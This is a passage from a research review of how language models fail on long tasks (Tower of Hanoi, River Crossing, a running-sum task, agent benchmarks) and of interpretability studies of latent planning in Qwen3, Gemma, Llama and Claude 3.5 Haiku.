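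Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a formula that allows for this. They suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which selects the relevant earlier tokens, is slightly inaccurate, and that these inaccuracies build up over a long text until the model outputs a wrong token. The errors at different steps are related, so multiplying independent probabilities fits the data poorly. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to:

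accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task, such as the number of moves. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% for 31 moves, 92% for 63, 46% for 127 and 14% for 255. Compared with the constant 99% in the table, this curve stays high for longer and then drops faster, which is closer to Claude's results.

To test the formula on the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk solution. They labelled the disks in random order so that the models could not reproduce a memorised answer, and gave the models a rule for which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, roughly as the formula predicts. Other causes could produce a similar curve, so the fit doesn't prove that attention causes the errors. But the models already had the rule, so a failure to find a plan can't explain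 the collapse.

Shojaee and colleagues had found a similar result when they put the recursive algorithm in the prompt, with the collapse still coming at about the same number of disks. They see this as a further weakness in reasoning, because following an algorithm should be easier than finding one. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the collapse to small random errors that accumulate. In this report's terms, both results point to a failure of execution rather than planning.

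Shojaee and colleagues also repeated their test with Checker Jumping, to rule out the possibility that the Tower of Hanoi algorithm had made no difference only because the models already knew it. This second test is weaker than it seems because the algorithm they supplied tries every move and backtracks from dead ends, which left the models to do almost all the searching.

### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

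In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds k people. An actor can't be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues originally used a boat for three in the larger puzzles. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in such a boat, so the models scored zero on puzzles with no solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the general rule that a puzzle is solvable only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1.

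Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from the revised version, explaining that the puzzles need a boat that holds four, which changes the problem. They maintain that their conclusion still holds because most of the models had already failed at three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution. This is a fair defence of the results for those models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the solvable puzzles that used a boat for two, so not all reasoning models of the time failed early.

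Gemini also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which has a simple solution despite its size. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is across, after 197 crossings. Every actor stays with their own agent, so no crossing breaks the safety rule. Gemini had the most trouble with puzzles that had four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, unlike the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi.

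### Moving the disks with tool calls

A model that writes out a whole solution has to keep track of the disks itself, and a single illegal move ruins the answer. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) removed both difficulties by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that moves one disk, blocks illegal moves and returns the new position. The models also saw the full history of their moves.

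The p^L formula does not apply to this version, because the model can recover from a bad move. The move wastes time, but the goal is never more than 2^N − 1 moves away. With the tool, the models failed at fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. If the earlier failures had come only from losing track of the disks or from a single slip, the tool should have helped.

The models often returned to earlier positions and made the same moves again. With eight disks, they repeated an earlier continuation about 40% of the time. Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with the best moves and with random ones, and found that the choices differed more from both as the number of disks grew. The models were following consistent patterns that did not lead to the goal.

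Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw similar loops when two Gemini 2.5 Pro agents took turns. The pair began to struggle at four disks, and in most attempts they made legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

These failures look more like failures of planning, because the models were given the current position and still chose moves that made no progress. Su and colleagues suggest that writing the whole solution at once lets a model reproduce a memorised sequence, whereas with the tool it must choose each move from the current position. The format may also contribute, because each tool call puts a new position and other text between moves, which could make it harder for a model to continue a pattern it has learned.

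Their conclusion that apparent reasoning is largely the repetition of likely patterns goes well beyond this evidence. They tested two models on one game and ran each test only once. A model that solves a given size half the time will fail it the other half, so chance alone could make the collapse seem to come a disk earlier or later. They also gave the tool only to the ordinary versions of the models, so the results don't show how a reasoning model would do with it.

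Running the tool version again with the alternating rule in the prompt would help to identify the cause. If the loops stopped, the models had probably lacked a plan; if they continued, the models were failing to carry out a plan they had. *LEAD* (2026) can separate the errors further. Its prompt contains the optimal strategy, and the model has to write down both its move and the resulting position, so a researcher can tell a wrong move from a correct move with a wrongly recorded result. Researchers could test planning itself by starting with the disks scattered over the three pegs, where the standard sequence of moves does not work.

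### Newer models

Later models still fail when puzzles become large enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy was high on small instances but fell quickly as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%.

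Utsho and colleagues expected accuracy to decline gradually under genuine reasoning and collapse abruptly under pattern matching, so they interpret the abrupt falls as evidence of pattern matching. But they also use the p^L formula for the Tower of Hanoi, and under that formula accuracy also collapses abruptly for a model that follows the right algorithm with occasional slips. They define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest. Any declining curve has such a point, so finding one does not show that the model has changed its method.

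The problem size at which models fail has also increased. The 1,729-step elevator plan that Corrêa and colleagues got from GPT-5 without tools is nearly seven times as long as the eight-disk solution. A model with 99% accuracy per step would have had about a one in 35 million chance of writing that plan without an error, so GPT-5's accuracy per step must have been far higher on this task.

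## A running-sum task that separates execution from planning

A model solving the Tower of Hanoi has to choose its moves and also keep track of the disks, so a wrong move can come from a bad plan or from an error in carrying it out. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The model gets all the instructions and facts it needs, so any errors it makes are in execution.

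### The task

The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words an integer from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives one or more of these words, called keys. It has to look up their values and add them to a running total that starts at zero. The keys are the plan, because they determine what to look up and in what order, and the dictionary is the knowledge. With one key per turn, a run might begin like this:

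| Turn | Key | Value | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 |

Suppose the model wrongly answers 67 in turn 2 and then answers 3 in turn 3. The turn 3 total is also wrong, but the model correctly subtracted 64 from its previous total. Step accuracy counts turn 3 as correct because it measures only the change from one total to the next. Task accuracy counts the run as a failure from turn 2 onwards because it requires every step so far to be right.

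### From step accuracy to horizon length

Horizon length is the number of steps at which task accuracy falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. To relate it to step accuracy, Sinha and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions. The model gets every step right with the same probability p, independently of the other steps, and it never repairs a mistake. The probability of H correct steps in a row is then p^H, as with the digits of a long sum. Setting this equal to the required success rate s gives the horizon:

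p^H = s

H × ln p = ln s

H = ln s / ln p

For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. The table also gives the horizon for a success rate of 80%.

| Step accuracy (p) | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, which grows smoothly as the error rate falls. A pass/fail test at a single length can still make this growth look like a jump, as with the eight-disk puzzle.

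A model whose step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% can complete tasks ten times as long, but on a chart of step accuracy, progress seems to be leveling off. This is the "illusion of diminishing returns" in the paper's title. But the formula doesn't show that such gains are easy. The model has to eliminate nine out of ten remaining errors, and only experiments can show whether a larger model does that.

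### Short horizons with one key per turn

Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The models received one key per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first total right every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models had longer horizons in both families, although every model received the same dictionary and keys.

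The perfect first turn is weaker evidence than it seems, because the total starts at zero and the model can answer with the first key's value without adding anything. Separate tests partly fill this gap. Models were almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up values or only had to add two given numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and was lowest when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty therefore seems to be combining the operations and keeping the total.

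A constant step accuracy of 95.5% would also produce a horizon of 15 steps. But accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, so the formula's first assumption, that step accuracy is constant, is wrong for these models.

### A model's own errors

The decline could have two causes. Models often do worse as their input gets longer, whatever it contains. They might also do worse because the conversation contains their own earlier mistakes, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

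Both effects appeared. With an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which must be due to length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that errors have this effect because models learn to predict text, and after many wrong answers another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

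*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports both effects in a different task. Editing errors into a model's earlier output made the rest of the output less accurate. Accuracy also fell as outputs grew longer when the share of errors stayed the same.

Self-conditioning can't explain the short horizons, though. A run counts towards the horizon only until its first mistake, and until then the model has no mistakes of its own to read. Something else must cause the first mistake, such as the growing length of the conversation or totals that tend to grow from two digits to three. After that, self-conditioning can turn one mistake into many, which matters a great deal for an agent that could otherwise have recovered.

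Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, broke each step down further. In each of 20 runs, Qwen3-8B processed 400 records in a row without written reasoning. For each record, it had to continue a count, copy a code, add two numbers and say whether the code had appeared before. It never got the count wrong in the 8,000 steps. Error rates for copying and adding stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step. The error rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.2% to 1.1% after step 200, partly because some of the later codes repeated ones from much earlier records.

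Serval then put irrelevant text before each record. The count went wrong in all 20 runs, while copying and adding showed no clear change. In another experiment, Serval edited one of the model's earlier answers to raise the count by 10. The model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct count came before every later record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

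Continuing from a wrong number differs from self-conditioning because the model inherits one error but makes no new ones. Its step accuracy stays perfect while every later count is wrong. Serval's results also show that parts of the same step fail at different rates and for different reasons, which a single p can hide. However, these results come from one small model and a very simple count. The running total of Sinha and colleagues, which needs a lookup and an addition at each step, does go wrong without irrelevant text.

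Accuracy improved when Sinha and colleagues hid older errors by showing the model only the most recent turns. This is possible here because the next total depends only on the last total and the new key. Asking models to check their earlier totals worked less well. The checks helped the Gemma3 models at first but used up their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks. *LEAD* found that, in long puzzles, isolating each step from the others helped more than just shortening the context.

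### What written reasoning changes

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer to those answers. Without the previous total, a model can get the right one only by adding up all the keys from the beginning. The reasoning models therefore probably did a hundred additions at turn 100, rather than doing the single addition to the old total more reliably.

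Reasoning models may work this way because developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers instead of likely continuations. Prompting the Gemma3 models to write out their steps, without such training, did not remove self-conditioning. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to correct them. The models improved little, and often repeated a mistake even after identifying it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between artificial mistakes and a model's own, which it can practise correcting during reinforcement learning.

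The largest difference appeared when Sinha and colleagues gave the models all the keys in a single turn and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, handled at most about six keys, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, handled more than 100. Among the leading models of mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

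Under the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude's to one in 1,900. Both figures are rough because they come from only 20 to 50 runs per model. The fivefold gap between GPT-5 and Claude is probably real, but the difference between Claude and Grok could easily be due to chance.

The formula is a poor explanation for the gap between V3 and R1. A horizon of six steps at 80% success would mean a step accuracy of about 96%, but V3 was almost perfect at turn 100 when it had one key per turn and a correct history. It could do the individual steps but could not carry out many of them before writing anything down. Written reasoning turns one hard calculation into a series of easy ones, each starting from a result already on the page, which is a change in method rather than a smooth rise in p.

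Using more tokens does not by itself have the same effect. The researchers had Gemma3 12B generate many direct answers in parallel, with about as many tokens in total as a chain of thought, but taking the most common answer helped only slightly.

A network could in principle learn to add a whole list in parallel, without intermediate steps. They therefore replaced the integers with 2 × 2 matrices to be multiplied in order, which is probably much harder to do in parallel. Even the largest models failed to multiply two matrices without written reasoning, but could multiply many more with it.

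The running-sum task shows both kinds of improvement at issue in the dispute over emergence. Horizons grow with model size, and the formula shows how gradual gains can produce that growth. The change from direct answers to written reasoning is abrupt and has a known cause other than scale, since V3 and R1 have the same number of parameters.

### The formula outside the running sum

On real tasks, the formula's assumptions can also fail in the opposite direction, so that models do better than it predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on office-style jobs that involve calls to simulated web services. It measured success rates on single subtasks and multiplied them to predict success on longer chains. For chains of two subtasks, predicted and actual success were both about 84%. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41%, but the models succeeded 74%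 of the time.

Part of the gap arises because a long chain is graded only on its last subtask and the earlier steps that subtask depends on, so an agent can skip some of the work. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains typically took 14 calls. The rest of the gap may arise because success on one subtask is not independent of success on the others. A model that handles the early subtasks in one simulated service tends to handle the later ones too. Agents also repair mistakes, contrary to the second assumption. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors within the same run and reports that agents recovered on their own from 56.8% of the later errors.

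*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same formula to METR's time horizons, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success. Ord presents this as a baseline and doesn't claim that the failure rate is exactly constant.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that researchers can't tell from success rates on tasks of different lengths whether the risk of failure rises or falls within a task. Suppose an agent has a constant step accuracy of 99.9% on half of all tasks and 90% on the other half. Over the first ten steps, 33% of runs fail. Of the remaining runs, 18% fail in the next ten steps, and 8% of those still left fail in the ten after that. The risk within each task is constant, but the overall failure rate falls because runs on the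 hard tasks tend to fail early. To measure how risk changes within a task, researchers need either repeated runs of the same tasks, together with some assumptions about them, or scores for each step, as in the running-sum experiment.

### Telling execution failures from planning failures

Shojaee and colleagues took the collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi as evidence of a limit on reasoning. The running-sum results show that this inference is unsafe, because accuracy also collapses with length on a task that requires no planning. They don't show that all the Hanoi failures were failures of execution. In Hanoi, a misplaced disk requires a new plan because the old sequence of moves no longer fits the position. The running sum doesn't test this kind of replanning, since the next key is the same whatever the model's total is.

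The evidence is much weaker for agents on realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures on three benchmarks for agents that kept repeating their earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require web searches and other tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). They acknowledge that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in these tasks.

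Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to this way of explaining failures because a reader of a finished transcript can't tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore the agent to a point partway through the run, change only the history it sees, and let it continue. The turn-100 experiment comes close, but it had no outside world to restore. By contrast, if a booking agent has already paid for the wrong flight, correcting the transcript does not undo the payment.

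They also cite an experiment in which models were far more likely to correct a wrong claim when it came from a user or a tool than when it came from their own reasoning. Correction rates differed by 23 to 93 percentage points, although the wording was identical. The turn-100 experiment put errors only in the model's own answers, so it can't show how models respond to errors from other sources.

Failures are hard to classify as planning or execution. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a language model annotated 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 24 runs, the first fault occurred while an agent was choosing a plan or action, and in 34 it occurred while an agent was carrying one out, so execution failed more often by that count. But the same annotations placed the fault in a plan or policy in 56 runs, so they could support either conclusion. In 37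 of 88 runs, the model also traced the failure to an earlier step than the one human annotators had marked as decisive.

A more reliable test would be to give a booking agent a correct list of checks, like the alternating rule for the Tower of Hanoi, and see whether the failures stop. Researchers would have to score each step as well as the final booking, and accept valid plans that depart from the list.

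Planning and execution failures are not independent, because the plan determines how many steps the agent can get wrong. Suppose an agent performs each step with 98% accuracy. If it plans to check four details of each of twelve flights, it has 48 steps and a 38% chance of making no mistakes. If it first discards all but the three cheapest flights, which may be all the traveller wants, it has 12 steps and a 78% chance. If the agent followed the longer plan and misread a baggage allowance, the transcript would show an execution error, even though a better plan would have made such an error much less likely.

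## Planning inside the model: Qwen-3 and Claude

The planning problems, the puzzles and the running sum are all scored on what a model writes, but a latent plan isn't written out. As with the booking agent's frequent-flyer number, the same transcript could result from either foresight or habit, so researchers have to examine the model's activations to tell them apart.

### Reading future text from activations

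The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations. Suppose a model has read a request for a story but has not yet written a word. If a probe can predict from the activations which animal the story will feature, the activations contain information about that animal.

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats such a result as evidence of planning. The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt in eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and trained probes on them to predict six properties of the coming response, including its length, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal in a story, and the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. The probes beat chance on all six. When asked to estimate the length or name the animal in advance,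 the models were much less accurate than the probes. In tests of length and animal choice, the probes worked better on larger models within each of four families, but model size did not predict how well the probes worked across families.

Some of these properties depend on the prompt as much as on any plan. A request for the capital of Portugal will get a shorter answer than a request for the country's history, and a probe could learn this difference from activations that represent only the question. Similarly, if a model replies in the language of the question, a probe can predict "oui" instead of "yes" just by detecting French. To prevent this shortcut, Dong and colleagues designed prompts in which the first word of the response would not reveal the property they wanted to predict. They left for future work the question of whether the model uses the information.

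Hanna and Ameisen argue that this question decides whether there is a plan at all. Their example is a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers from the activations at an early one, but the model can produce each number without planning, by adding 2 to the previous one. Probes can also pick up information that the model doesn't use to produce its output.

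To check this, they repeated the animal experiment with Qwen3 models and Llama 3 8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used. The probe worked about as well on Llama 3 as in the original study. They then paired prompts that had led to different animals and replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. If those activations determined the animal, it should have changed to match. In every model they tested this way, that happened in fewer than 10% of cases, and the animal usually stayed the same.

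The models may still have had a plan, because the earlier prompt tokens kept their original activations and might also have contained the choice. But the text gave no sign of one either. In one story the model introduced "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would have suited many other animals.

### Two conditions for a latent plan

To count a model as planning, Hanna and Ameisen require a representation that has two effects. It must cause the model to produce a particular word or idea at least two tokens later (forward planning), and to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning).

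The main example is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model might complete with "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun, but the noun determines which is correct. If a representation of "accountant" is already active at "is", and causes the model to write both "an" and "accountant", it meets both conditions.

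By contrast, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning only, because the model doesn't need to represent Austin to write the next word, "is", which would be the same whatever the capital is called.

### Features, ablation and steering

To test for these effects, researchers have to find the representation of "accountant" and change it. Individual neurons are hard to use for this because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate one component of the model using many more units, only a few of which are active at once. These units, called features, are easier to interpret because each tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Hanna and Ameisen's transcoders have 163,840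 features for each layer of the model.

A researcher labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and listing the words whose probability it raises. The label is only a hypothesis, which the researcher can test by changing the feature while the model runs. The researcher can set the feature to zero (ablation), or strengthen it or activate it where it was inactive (steering). If the model becomes less likely to write "an" when the accountant feature is set to zero, and more likely when the feature is strengthened, the feature helps cause the choice. Researchers can also trace which features activate which others in a diagram called a circuit.

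### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Hanna and Ameisen based their two conditions on an earlier Anthropic study of rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

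The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise the line, choosing a rhyme only at the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" and no longer contained a comparison. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had activated other features that prepare for phrases such as "like a". The "rabbit" features therefore influenced both the final word and the words leading to it, as the two conditions require. Of the tokens the researchers tried, steering had an effect only at the line break.

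They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about boxes of books, activating the "rabbit" features led the model to write that the pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". Those verbs suit a rabbit better than a book, so the model seems to have chosen them to fit the new ending.

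Lindsey and colleagues describe such cases as existence proofs. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their transcoder missed the others or because the model does not always plan. Across all topics, the method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. The experiment also covers only one size of model, so it can't show whether smaller models plan.

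### Choosing "a" or "an" in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen studied the effect of model size using five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used descriptions of 458 professions and objects, of which 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". Claude 4 Sonnet generated the descriptions, and the researchers checked them and rewrote some. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they measured recall separately for each article, which is how often the model wrote that article when the noun required it.

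Every model had a recall above 80% for "a". For "an", the two smallest models scored zero because they always wrote "a". Recall for "an" rose smoothly through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and exceeded 80% only at 14 billion.

When the researchers supplied the correct article, the smaller models usually produced the intended noun. In a second task, the models completed sentences about animals, such as one in which there were 5 dogs but 4 left, so the correct continuation was "there is 1 dog". Small models wrote "there are 1 dog". They had subtracted correctly, but the result had not affected the verb.

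The circuits suggest why the mid-sized models succeed only some of the time. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activate features that favour "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also have such planning features, but far fewer were active when the models failed than when they correctly chose "an". The two smallest models rarely had any active, while the largest had many active even when it got the article wrong.

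To test whether the features mattered, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero in cases where a model had succeeded, and "an" became less likely. In cases where a model had failed, they raised the features to five times their usual strength, and "an" became much more likely. This worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models as well as the largest. Strengthening randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect on nouns that take "a", probably because a model can get those right by defaulting to "a".

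The "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" mostly through intermediate features, as the circuit suggests. The researchers tested the simpler explanation that they raise it directly, just because the two words often occur together. They strengthened the planning features again but held all the other features constant, so that the planning features could not act through them, and the effect became much weaker. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word, but this is much less plausible for "is 1", where they found a similar circuit.

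The size at which the ability appears depends on the task. On the sentences about animals, the 4-billion-parameter model chose "is" slightly less than half the time, while the 8-billion-parameter model always chose it when it was correct. In Spanish, where the model must write "el" or "la" before a noun, no model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it. Chinese nouns need a measure word before them, like "loaf" in "loaf of bread". In a test with ten Chinese sentences, the researchers swapped the planning features of one sentence for those of another. The measure word changed to match in 20% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, and larger models generally succeeded more often.

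The results also depend on training. The Qwen3 models in the main experiments were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. Versions without this tuning had higher recall of "an" at every size from 1.7 billion parameters up, but did much worse on "is". A researcher who tested only the tuned models would conclude that a model with 1.7 billion parameters cannot choose "an", although the untuned version sometimes does.

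### Couplets in Qwen3

Choosing an article requires planning only one word ahead. To look for longer plans like those in Claude, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if words with only matching vowel sounds, such as "craze" and "page", counted as rhymes.

The circuits in the larger models look more like improvisation than planning. The models start the second line with little sign of a plan. Features that signal the line is nearly over then cause the models to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound, which influences the last word of the second.

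The researchers next tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its sound and activated those for the sound of another couplet, at strengths chosen by trial and error. In the best cases, about 40% of the new lines ended with the new rhyme. This is fairly good evidence of forward planning, since the models often failed to rhyme even without interference.

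Testing for backward planning was harder. Suppose the first line ends in "stayed" and the original second line is "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". When Hanna and Ameisen steer the model towards words that rhyme with "night", it writes "Hope flickers in the candle light". If the model has planned backward, "Hope flickers in the candle" should make the new rhyme easier to reach than "Hope flickers where the shadows" does. They removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the model complete them while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It reached the rhyme about equally often from both. In the larger models, steering had changed the middle of the line more than random variation would, but the changes did not help the models reach the rhyme.

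The researchers found hints of planning over a few words. Some circuits contained a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in simple children's stories, larger models were more likely to write a suitable phrase around the word, such as "a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs made sense and contained the word in a fitting context.

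### Signs of planning at 1 billion parameters

In *What's the Plan?*, published at almost the same time, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They claim that planning is present from 1 billion parameters, a much lower starting point.

They steered the models without a transcoder. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", for example, they averaged the activations for many first lines with each ending and added the difference between the two averages to a single token of a new prompt. In most models, the steered lines had the new rhyme nearly as often as unsteered lines had the correct one. One line about soaring "where true joy will sing" became one about soaring "bathed in a golden light".

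Maar and colleagues also measured backward planning by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model finish what was left. The prompt then gave no reason to rhyme, so if the model still produced a rhyme, the remaining words must have made it more likely. All 23 models produced the rhyme more often than chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

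This test is better at detecting a small contribution from the words in the middle. In Hanna and Ameisen's version, the steering already favoured the new rhyme, which could have hidden any extra effect of those words. But neither the size nor the presence of that contribution shows how far ahead the preparation starts. A model that first represents "light" just before writing "golden" would still pass this test, because "golden" alone makes "light" more likely. The two studies could both be right if Qwen3 plans over a few words but not over a whole line.

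In a second task, Maar and colleagues used questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". Steering towards the other noun changed how often all 23 models wrote "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models always wrote "a", but the two results are compatible, because steering can change how often a model writes each article even if the model can't choose the right one for most nouns. The steering is also less specific, because the average difference between questions about eyes and questions about hearts may include a direct preference for "an", which would change the article without any plan for the noun. Hanna and Ameisen addressed this possibility by holding the other features constant in their test.

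Maar and colleagues agree that the signs of planning are weaker in smaller models. Their measures generally increase with size and with instruction tuning.

### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Ma and Rui studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, comparing what a probe can decode from a model's activations with what the model uses. Their probes predicted the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. To see whether these activations held special information, they compared the probe's accuracy at the line break with its accuracy one token later. In Gemma 3, the difference rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the other two families, only the largest model showed a clear difference.

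They then replaced the activations at one token with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme. They did this separately at the last word of the first line and at the line break.

| Model | New rhyme after a swap at the last word | New rhyme after a swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
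| Llama 3, 1 billion | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model depended strongly on the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had. In that model, five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe could read the rhyme at the line break, but changing the activations there almost never changed the rhyme. A model therefore doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can decode from it.

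A change of rhyme after a swap at the last word is weak evidence of planning, because a model that writes the second line without planning and retrieves the rhyme sound only at the end would also switch. Maar and colleagues count successful steering at the last word as forward planning, so their claim that small models plan depends mainly on the words in the middle of the line. Conversely, a failed swap at the line break doesn't rule out that the model uses information there. Ma and Rui left the original last word in place when they made that swap, so a model that used both sources could have kept the old rhyme because the last word had more influence.

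In Gemma 3, the results at the line break look like emergence, with almost nothing at the first three sizes and 67% at the fourth. The jump is too large to be noise, although the estimate rests on only five pairs of prompts. Size alone does not explain it, because Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break also works in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which is smaller than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model where the swap had no effect. The jump also reflects a change in where the model gets the rhyme, since the smaller Gemma models responded strongly to a swap at the last word.

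### Whether latent planning emerges

Hanna and Ameisen titled their paper *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, and their results for the word "an" fit Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, because the smallest tuned models lack the ability and the largest have it. The results are much weaker evidence that the ability appears sharply, since recall rises smoothly through the middle sizes and planning features appear in models that still often fail.

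Recall rises smoothly with model size even though it is calculated from pass/fail results. This can happen if "an" becomes more likely than "a" at different sizes for different nouns. The smallest models' scores of zero could hide some progress, which the probability of "an" would measure better. But the small models also have few active planning features, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap between small and large models.

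The circuits are also relevant to whether emergent abilities can be predicted. A researcher with only the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models could have seen that they succeeded when their planning features were active, and that strengthening those features corrected failures. This would have been a reason to expect a larger model to do better, but it would not have shown at what size the model would become reliable. Nobody made such a forecast before testing the 14-billion-parameter model, so the idea is untested.

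The case for emergence is stronger here than for most abilities under Krakauer and colleagues' stricter standard, because a small set of internal variables helps to explain the behaviour. But the planning features account for only a modest share of the total influence on the model's choice of "an". Hanna and Ameisen also found different mechanisms for articles and couplets. They describe abilities that a model learns one at a time, starting with common tasks, rather than a general ability to plan that appears at a certain size.

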